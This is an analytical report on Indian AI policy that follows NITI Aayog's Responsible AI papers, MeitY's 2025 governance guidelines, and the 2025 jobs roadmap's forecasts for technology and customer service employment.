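NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI* approach document of 2021 suggested that companies set up ethics boards, use self-assessment guides and bring in outside auditors. Start-ups could keep costs down by making one senior manager responsible and using free tools. The document also proposed that universities teach ethics in AI courses and extend their research review boards, which mostly dealt with medical studies, to AI. It suggested that the government consider requiring researchers who wanted public money to submit a statement of their work's likely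 social impact.

NITI Aayog changed its plan for overseeing its AI principles during 2020. *Towards Responsible #AIforAll*, the July draft of Part 1, recommended that a research institution manage them. By November NITI Aayog preferred a new body, the Council for Ethics and Technology, described in *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, the draft of Part 2. The council would advise existing regulators and help them avoid contradictory rules, but would not enforce anything itself. Its members would include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, and representatives of industry and civil society.

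Satish and Syal kept the council in the final version and added experts on the environment, cybersecurity and national security. They gave the council and the regulators the job of deciding which uses of AI were high-risk, so the plan for compulsory rules depended on a body that did not yet exist. In 2025 MeitY's advisers proposed a different body, an AI Governance Group, to coordinate policy across the government.

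The draft's plan for ethics committees was also weakened. In November 2020 NITI Aayog wanted a committee for each public AI purchase, with members free of conflicts of interest. The committee would assess possible harm, recommend whether to approve the system, record its reviews, and ensure that people could complain and whistleblowers were protected. In the final version, Satish and Syal said only that a project might have an expert committee, depending on its use. They warned against extra layers of regulation and against a process that existed merely to issue clearances, and they left out the protection for whistleblowers. This happened in 2021, under Kant, so NITI Aayog was already giving up some safeguards for speed before Subrahmanyam arrived.

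The Centre for Internet and Society had criticised the 2018 strategy but was more positive about the principles. In *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* (Mohandas, Basu and Tandon, 2020), it welcomed the July draft as a "significant statement of intent" but wanted further work to turn it into a constitutionally sound framework that people could act on.

The final papers partly address both. In the draft, NITI Aayog had only named the principles. In Part 1 it defined each of them and listed the constitutional articles behind them, and in Part 2 it assigned tasks to particular groups. It did not say whether the comments had prompted these changes, and most of the tasks remained suggestions.

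### What NITI Aayog published afterwards

In November 2022 NITI Aayog published a paper applying the principles to a single technology, facial recognition. Analytics Drift describes it as the third paper in the Responsible AI series. The choice of technology made sense because NITI Aayog had already discussed its potential for mass surveillance in Part 1 and its biases in Part 2.

The series seems to have ended there. More than two years into Subrahmanyam's term, NITI Aayog's IT and telecom division listed four AI papers in *Information Disclosed on own Initiative* (June 2025): the 2018 strategy, the two 2021 papers and the one on facial recognition. None of the four later roadmaps is mainly about responsible AI.

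The growth roadmap contains safeguards, including audits of high-risk AI systems in banking, incident reporting and fairness rules. Incident reporting resembles the airline model NITI Aayog admired in 2018, because investigators can only learn from failures they hear about. But in 2021 NITI Aayog started from people's rights and worked towards rules for every industry, whereas the growth roadmap starts from particular industries and presents its proposals for them as ways to help companies use AI. A bank that can show an auditor how it makes lending decisions will find it easier to automate them. Similarly, the privacy labels in the proposed data market both protect individuals and reassure buyers.

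These safeguards could still do a lot of good. An audit protects a borrower whether the bank's motive is justice or profit. But the approach gives companies little reason to protect people whose trust they do not need, such as someone a system has wrongly rejected who will never be a customer.

### MeitY's guidelines of November 2025

The work on ethics may have passed to MeitY, which is the main alternative to the explanation that NITI Aayog lost interest in it. The Observer Research Foundation's *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIForAll* predicted a wave of efforts in 2022 to turn AI principles into technical and legal measures. MeitY took longer, publishing a report on AI governance in January 2025 and its final guidelines on 5 November, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025).

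The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) took their seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank of India committee on AI in finance and adapted them for other industries. The guidelines did not credit the principles to NITI Aayog, which they listed among the advisory bodies in their proposed governance system. The sutras still overlap a good deal with NITI Aayog's own principles.

| NITI Aayog, 2021 | MeitY's committee, 2025 |
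|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Safety, resilience and sustainability |
| Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and equity |
| Privacy and security | No separate principle; security comes under safety |
| Transparency | Understandable by design |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Positive human values | People first |
| No equivalent | Trust is the foundation |
| No equivalent | Innovation over restraint |

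The omission of privacy is less serious than it looks, because the data protection bill was still before Parliament in 2021, whereas MeitY's 2025 committee could count data protection among the existing laws that apply to AI. The principle of "Innovation over restraint" is a bigger change. NITI Aayog had asked for a balance between innovation and protection, but the committee said that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

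The committee also relied more on voluntary measures. Satish and Syal had recommended compulsory responsible AI practices for high-risk uses. The committee preferred to begin with voluntary commitments and perhaps make some compulsory as the industry matured, though it allowed for extra obligations in sensitive cases. It saw no need yet for a separate AI law. In December the Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that the guidelines did not allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI. But it also called them "principle-based and not prescriptive" and left enforcement to each industry's regulator, so any actual restriction has to come from existing law.

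The committee's position on liability was closer to the 2018 strategy than to the 2021 principles. It proposed a graded system in which a company's responsibility depends on its role, the level of risk and whether it took due care. The negligence test and safe harbours in NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy were also based on due care.

The people involved are the best evidence that NITI Aayog's work continued at MeitY. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the drafting committee. He and his team had contributed to both 2021 papers, according to CeRAI's *Responsible AI policy*, a page from the institute's centre for responsible AI. SCC Online's *MeitY launches India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) names seven drafters, including NITI Aayog fellows Amlan Mohanty and Debjani Ghosh. MeitY set up the committee in July 2025,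 two months before Ghosh's Frontier Tech Hub published the growth roadmap, so she was involved in the government's AI rules and its growth plans at about the same time.

The handover to MeitY only partly explains why NITI Aayog stopped publishing on responsible AI after 2022. It had published three papers on the subject after MeitY became the lead body, so it could have continued. The handover is a more convincing explanation from March 2024, when the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. For a little over a year before that, most of it under Subrahmanyam, NITI Aayog had stopped publishing on the subject and MeitY's programme had not yet begun.

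## What the papers say about jobs and skills

Seven years before the jobs roadmap, NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy included a chapter on skills, which cited a NASSCOM forecast that 46% of Indian workers would have new or radically changed jobs by 2022. NITI Aayog worried most about outsourcing, in which Indian companies write software, keep accounts and answer calls for foreign clients. Automation and protectionism might lead those clients to bring the work home ("in-shoring") or to do it without workers ("no-shoring"). The strategy also cited a McKinsey prediction that automation would reduce jobs in farming and add them in construction.

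### Replacement work and retraining in 2018

NITI Aayog's main idea for replacing lost outsourcing jobs was data annotation, which means labelling images or transcribing speech so that AI systems can learn from them. The work needs little expertise, and Indians could do it cheaply for companies worldwide. NITI Aayog suggested encouraging it with tax holidays or by letting companies count it as corporate social responsibility.

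The strategy's example was Samasource, a company that trains poor people for digital work, including through a three-week course in image annotation. But Samasource had hired only about 8,000 people in ten years across Kenya, Uganda, Haiti and India, while Indian outsourcing employs millions. In the jobs roadmap, NITI Aayog cited the customer service company Teleperformance, which had noted the hiring of thousands of annotators, AI trainers and other new specialists. These examples show that the replacement work exists, but they are weak evidence that it can absorb as many workers as NITI Aayog hoped in 2018.

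NITI Aayog also considered who should pay for retraining. Companies lose working time when their staff take courses, so they may offer too few. NITI Aayog suggested that the government share the cost and listed several options: a payroll tax to fund courses, tax deductions for companies that retrain people, grants for small firms, and a special tax on companies that spend too little on training. It warned that companies could misuse such incentives as long as India had no common standard for courses.

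For students, it proposed more project work in schools, online courses that count towards a degree, and one-year courses in AI for graduates of other subjects. By some of the estimates it cited, almost 80% of India's engineering graduates were unemployable when they left college.

### The committee on AI and employment

The chapter ends with a proposal for a standing committee or task force to report on how AI was changing employment across the Indian economy. The government would have used its findings to decide which courses and industries to support.

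The nearest equivalent came almost eight years later, when Sitharaman's budget speech of February 2026 proposed an "Education to Employment and Enterprises Standing Committee". Its tasks would include assessing AI's impact on jobs and skills, as Free Press Journal reported. Chhibber, NITI Aayog's acting chief executive, chaired the committee's first meeting on 22 May 2026, according to Education21's *First meeting of the High Powered 'Education to Employment and Enterprise'* (2026). Subrahmanyam had left by then, but two people involved in the jobs roadmap took part. Ghosh attended, and Sonia Pant, a NITI Aayog official who had sat on the roadmap's expert council, gave a presentation on the services sector.

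The new committee has a narrower purpose than the one NITI Aayog proposed in 2018. Its main goal is to win India 10% of the global services market by 2047, and AI's effect on jobs is one item on its agenda. At the first meeting, members also discussed informal work and the movement of labour out of farming. Education21 lists ministries, four state governments and five business bodies among the members, but no trade union.

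### Job losses as a risk in 2021

Part 1 of NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIFORALL* (2021) lists job losses as one of the two risks to society as a whole, since even a fair and accurate program can put a clerk out of work. The remedy therefore had to come from government policy, and none of its seven principles mentions employment.

The discussion takes up about a page and rests on little evidence. NITI Aayog cited a report on the high potential for automating Indian jobs, which it credited to "Oxford Economic Forecast", although the footnote links to a McKinsey study. It also cited NASSCOM's finding that companies had tested and adopted a lot of automation during the pandemic. It then proposed four steps:

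- study the effect of automation on jobs more rigorously and develop policies to match
- offer incentives and programmes for lifelong learning, and reform education
- safeguard the interests of people in new kinds of work, such as gig workers
- plan for the long term to gain the economic benefits of AI

NITI Aayog proposed safeguards for gig workers but did not say what they should be. The proposal still dealt with how workers are treated, as well as how they are trained. The jobs roadmap has no equivalent. For people who lose their jobs, it recommends training but no income support, severance pay or other help.

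### What the jobs roadmap forecasts

The jobs roadmap covers two groups of workers. Technology workers are employed in IT services or do technology jobs in other industries, such as banking. Customer experience (CX) workers answer calls and handle complaints.

Both groups are a small part of Indian employment. The roadmap's 8 million technology workers equal less than 2% of the 490 million informal workers NITI Aayog counted in another report the same week. NITI Aayog also wrote that technology services employ 13% of the total workforce, and in 2018 it put outsourcing's share at roughly 15%. Neither figure can be right for the country as a whole, but NITI Aayog may have meant a share of formal employment.

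The forecast has two scenarios for 2031. In the bad one, "headwinds" prevail: AI makes workers more productive, foreign competitors use AI in place of Indian staff, and the world economy is unstable. In the good one, "tailwinds" such as new uses of AI and new types of job outweigh the headwinds.

| Workforce | 2023 | 2031, bad scenario | 2031, good scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million (down 1.5–2 million) | 10 million (up 2–2.5 million) |
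| Customer experience | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million (down 0.2–0.7 million) | 3.1 million (up 0.6–1.1 million) |
| Both | 9.5–10.5 million | 7.8 million (down 1.7–2.7 million) | 13.1 million (up 2.6–3.6 million) |

At the launch, NITI Aayog said the sector could create "up to 4 million new jobs in the next five years", according to IANS's *India's tech services sector can create up to 4 million jobs*. Ghosh's foreword gives the same number, alongside a possible loss of 1.5 million jobs. The roadmap does not show how NITI Aayog arrived at 4 million, and no net gain in the table is that large.

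The 4 million figure is most likely the difference between the two technology scenarios, 10 million and 6 million. In that case, Ghosh measured the loss against the 2023 workforce but the gain against the bad scenario. NITI Aayog may instead have rounded up 3.6 million, the largest possible gain for both groups. Either way, the net increase in technology jobs would be 2–2.5 million over the eight years from 2023.

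All of these are net figures, so they don't show how many people lose their jobs along the way. If 2 million of today's technology jobs disappeared, the workforce could still reach 10 million, but employers would have to create 4–4.5 million new jobs, and many of those might go to different people in different cities.

### The assumptions behind the gain

The good scenario depends on sales growing faster than the price per full-time worker, which is what clients pay for one person's work. NITI Aayog expected the IT services industry to grow by 3–9% a year and this price to rise by 5–8% a year as staff used AI and became more skilled. The number of workers equals sales divided by the price per worker, so if both grow at the same rate, the industry earns more without employing more people.

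Applying these rates to the whole technology workforce for eight years gives a rough check on the forecast:

| Yearly growth in sales | Yearly growth in price per worker | Technology workforce in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5% | 10.1–10.8 million |
| 9% | 8% | 8.1–8.6 million |
| 6% | 6.5% | 7.2–7.7 million |
| 3% | 8% | 5.1–5.5 million |

In the third row, which uses the middle of both ranges, the workforce shrinks slightly. NITI Aayog's good scenario of 10 million requires sales to grow at almost the fastest rate and prices at almost the slowest. Its bad scenario of 6 million is milder than the worst combination of rates. NITI Aayog did not publish its full calculation and adjusted the results for technology jobs in other industries, so it may have applied the rates differently. But on its own assumptions, a large gain in jobs looks like the optimistic end of the range.

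The evidence on productivity comes from the Boston Consulting Group, which observed more than 35 pilot projects. AI made software development 10–20% more productive overall. The gain was 15–25% in writing code, testing and documentation, but at most 10% in working out what the client wanted. For simple applications, such as a dashboard, the gain could reach 50–60%. These pilots took place before October 2025, so current tools can probably do more.

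In its roadmap, NITI Aayog used two invented workers to show who is most at risk from AI. Rekha, a junior software tester in Pune, designs and runs tests, which AI can do easily. Senior testers also analyse requirements and look for unusual cases, but Rekha is too junior to get that work. Aman, in Chennai, handles the simplest technical support requests, and NITI Aayog wrote that AI could already replace him "seamlessly". He might move up to harder support work, but the roadmap does not say how many such posts there would be.

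The reasons for optimism are more varied. IT companies could sell AI services to clients' research departments, for example to help design drugs. Foreign companies are opening offices in India to develop their own AI. NITI Aayog also expected new occupations, including an "Ethical AI Specialist" who would check systems for bias and discrimination. Responsible AI, which the 2021 papers presented as a set of duties, would therefore create jobs.

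NITI Aayog also expected translation and accent-changing software to bring call centre work to India, whereas in 2018 it had feared that automation would take such work away. The software could do both, because it removes a barrier for Indian workers but also for workers in other low-wage countries, which makes India's supply of English speakers less of an advantage.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than NITI Aayog suggested. It quoted a World Economic Forum projection of 69 million new roles worldwide by 2027, against 83 million existing jobs facing disruption. If disruption means loss, the world would have 14 million fewer jobs.

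### The India AI Talent Mission

To bring about the good scenario, NITI Aayog proposed an India AI Talent Mission, which would make India the world centre of AI talent by 2035. It complained that ministries, companies and universities ran overlapping training programmes without coordinating them. The mission would have three parts of its own and share two with the IndiaAI Mission:

1. **Education.** Schools and undergraduate courses would teach AI, more colleges would open AI departments, and the government would fund many more doctoral students. India produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year.
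2. **Recruitment from abroad.** Returning researchers would get grants, good salaries and priority use of public computers, and foreigners could apply for an AI Talent Visa. Nearly 44% of India's top AI researchers work in other countries.
3. **Retraining.** Technology workers could take flexible master's and doctoral programmes, and the government's apprenticeship and skills schemes would offer basic AI courses.
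4. **Open resources.** A public portal would hold datasets, AI models and benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.
5. **Computing power.** Students, start-ups and researchers would get different levels of access to a national network.

Of the mission's three parts, retraining matters most to people like Rekha and Aman but is described in the least detail. A doctoral programme is unlikely to help someone whose job is resetting passwords. NITI Aayog set no budget and no target for the number of people to retrain. It also dropped the 2018 idea of taxing companies that neglect training. The roadmap calls on industry to cooperate but places no obligation on employers. Five industry executives sat on its expert council.

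Enrolling people is also easier than training them. NITI Aayog noted that 1.86 million undergraduates had signed up for virtual internships under a programme run with Microsoft, but few completed them.

The mission could reduce the shortage of AI specialists. NITI Aayog cited a NASSCOM report that India had only half the specialists it needed, and that demand would rise from 800,000–850,000 in 2024 to more than 1.25 million in 2026. But training cannot remove the other problems, such as foreign competition. It may also raise the price per worker. Under the roadmap's assumptions, a higher price reduces the number of workers needed unless the extra skill brings in more business.

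It is unclear whether the government has adopted or funded the mission. In August 2026, after Subrahmanyam had left, NITI Aayog returned to training and proposed five reforms to the whole skills system. According to Business Today's *NITI Aayog calls for overhaul of India’s skilling system* (2026), these were teaching skills earlier, involving industry more, linking programmes to their results, expanding apprenticeships and improving career advice. Judging programmes by results would at least show which courses people join but do not finish.

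### Subrahmanyam on tasks and jobs

In his foreword to the jobs roadmap, Subrahmanyam wrote that whether India's technology sector lost jobs by 2031 or created new ones would depend on choices made today. He sounded more reassuring at the Bengaluru Skill Summit in November 2025, where he said that AI removes roles and tasks, not jobs, and that new work depends on training.

The roadmap supports what Subrahmanyam says about training and partly supports what he says about tasks. NITI Aayog broke each occupation into tasks and found that AI could do some of them, help with others and create new ones. For example, a full-stack developer, who builds the visible and hidden parts of a website, would spend less time on routine code and more on connecting AI models and limiting what they can do.

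But removing tasks can also remove jobs. If AI does half the work of ten testers, their employer can give them other work, take on twice as many projects, or keep only five of them. In NITI Aayog's bad scenario, employers across the country make the third choice, and there are at least 1.5 million fewer technology jobs. Subrahmanyam's statement therefore fits the good scenario better than it fits the roadmap as a whole. It is closer to the growth roadmap, in which NITI Aayog assumed that every displaced worker would find another job.

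Researchers at CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, took up the same distinction in October 2026. They wrote that AI "rarely replaces a job wholesale" and more often automates a bundle of tasks, according to IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026). They divided the affected jobs into those where a person mostly checks AI's work and those where the person still leads and uses AI as a tool. Their evidence came from fields including outsourcing, law, sanitation and software, and every job in their sample had changed.

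This supports Subrahmanyam's description of how AI changes work, but it does not show how many people will have work. A job reduced to checking may need fewer people. The researchers treated tasks, jobs, occupations and labour market outcomes as four separate levels. They also warned that looking at whole professions can hide effects on particular groups of workers, as Hindustan Times' *AI may automate specific tasks, not entire jobs* (2026) reported. One such group is junior staff, whose duties may change even where their posts remain, according to Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026).

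V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, was more worried about beginners. In Free Press Journal's *'Bottom Rungs Being Sawn Off'* (2026), he warned that AI could automate the routine work through which new managers learn their trade, and urged business schools to teach judgement and critical thinking instead. A similar problem arises in one of the jobs roadmap's models of a future IT company, in which AI does much of the entry-level work and people supervise it. A company that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of experienced supervisors, and retraining existing staff does not solve that.

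### The report on informal workers

On 8 October 2025, two days before the jobs roadmap, NITI Aayog released *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, which it produced with the consultancy Deloitte. The paper covers how AI and other new technologies could improve the lives of India's 490 million informal workers, who contribute nearly half of GDP but are mostly outside formal social protection, IANS reported. That is almost fifty times the number of workers covered by the jobs roadmap.

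The report is good evidence that the inclusive aim of #AIforAll survived under Subrahmanyam. It discusses how AI might help people in poor jobs, whereas the usual concern is that AI might threaten good ones. But the two subjects overlap, because a call centre worker who loses a formal job may end up in informal work. In the jobs roadmap, NITI Aayog mentioned informal workers mainly to say that they had little access to formal training. It put their number at about 400 million, 90 million fewer than in the report it had published two days earlier.

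### Evidence from 2026

The evidence so far does not show which of the roadmap's scenarios is coming true. AI's share of hiring in India has risen steadily, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026). That fits the forecast of new AI roles, but the share could rise even if total hiring fell.

The World Bank's World Development Report estimated that AI had affected 4% of jobs in India, a smaller share than in developed countries, according to the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Affected jobs are not necessarily lost, but 4% of the informal workforce alone would be about 20 million people, roughly twice the number of technology and customer service workers in the jobs roadmap. A forecast limited to those two groups may therefore miss much of AI's effect.

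The government has meanwhile begun to look outside the technology industry for professions less exposed to AI. In October 2026 the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said it was identifying such professions, with attention to fields where technology can make people more productive without replacing them, according to the news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026).
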